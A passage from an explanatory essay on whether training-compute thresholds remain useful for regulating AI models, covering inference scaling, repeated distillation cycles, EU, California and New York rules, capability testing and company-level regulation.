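Ruiloba Portilla tested the concern against published results and found that training thresholds are still useful, because models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. But the rate at which tokens replaced training compute in those data is consistent with Ord's example. Using 10,000 times as many tokens would replace 2.9 orders of magnitude of training compute at the rate Ruiloba Portilla states, or 3.5 at the rate implied by the token counts. Both are close to the three orders of magnitude in his example.

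The disagreement is about whether the gains continue over such a wide range. Ruiloba Portilla's curves level off, but the UK's AI Security Institute found many individual models still improving at tens of millions of tokens. This probably depends on the task, since extra attempts help much more when a program can check the answers.

A training threshold can still identify the models that are likely to be the most capable, given similar inference. That is enough for a law used to select models for closer examination. But a ban meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach has to account for how capable a model below the threshold could become with much more inference. The threshold can't show this, so the ban has to allow a wide safety margin.

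Ord considers two ways to adapt the thresholds. One is a lower limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. This would catch the model in the example, but it would complicate the rules, and regulators would have to decide which models qualify.

The other is to add inference to the total. The February essay objects that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas the amount of inference depends on how people use those objects. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't know whether someone will run the model for a minute or a month. This objection is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can measure and limit inference there.

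A regulator can also account for inference without adding it to the total, by requiring developers to test each model with a large inference budget. According to Ord, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks.

### Inference as part of training

Ord is also concerned that developers will use long inference to produce training data, distil the results into a new model and repeat the cycle, as with AlphaGo Zero. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games, at 25,000 games per round, amount to about 1,160 rounds.

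It is uncertain whether this can take language models as far. Ord lists several possible obstacles: the improvement might stop after a few rounds, each round might take too long, or it might work only in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, Ord saw no evidence that AI companies had made the full cycle work for language models.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious challenge. Cheaper inference and smaller, longer-trained models make it easier to generate large amounts of good reasoning, though public data can't show whether companies are running the full cycle.

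The cycle is a problem only for rules that don't count data generation. Under the EU guidelines, each round adds the computation for its private data to the model's total, and later development by the same company belongs to the same model, so enough rounds will push the model over the threshold. California and New York count the repeated training but don't mention the long reasoning between training rounds, which may be the larger part of the computation. Under limits on single runs, a developer could also split the work into many small rounds, unless the rules count them together.

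Secrecy is a further difficulty. Ord points out that the AI Act requires oversight only when a model reaches the EU market, so a company could improve its internal models for a long time without outsiders noticing. The European Commission does expect developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these duties, too, apply only to models or developers already identified by their compute count.

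### Regulating something other than computation

In the 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker doubts that any fixed amount of training compute is a good guide to risk. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate their ability to predict what models of a given size can do.

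Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year as a first filter, which lets regulators concentrate on a few potentially dangerous models and leave most others alone. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter if a later examination can correct them, as EU law allows. Hooker's objection is therefore more serious for a hard cap, where the number alone determines what people may build. MIRI and Aguirre would answer that a simple number is easier for rival countries to verify and can be set low enough to allow for errors.

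Regulators could instead test what a model can do. This avoids the problem of counting computation, because the test doesn't depend on whether an ability came from training, a teacher model or years of accumulated notes. But testers need a trained model, and by then any danger from training it has already arisen. The result also depends on the test conditions, since a model that fails with a short time limit and no saved files may succeed with more time and access to its notes. Testers should therefore give it at least as much inference, and as large a store of notes, as it could have in real use.

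Compute has advantages over tests. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers plan their computation in advance, and outsiders can check a data centre's chips and electricity use. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what follows.

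A third option is to regulate companies instead of models. Ord cites a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan to do this, and thinks secret internal progress may strengthen the case for it. Rules for a whole company can cover its unreleased models, the data they generate and the notes they share, without anyone having to assign each computation to a particular model.

Stored work can move from one company to another, which weakens this approach. California's SB 53 combines the two methods by reserving most duties for developers that train a model above 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small firm that trains a student model on the outputs of a larger company's model meets neither condition. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day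 pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.
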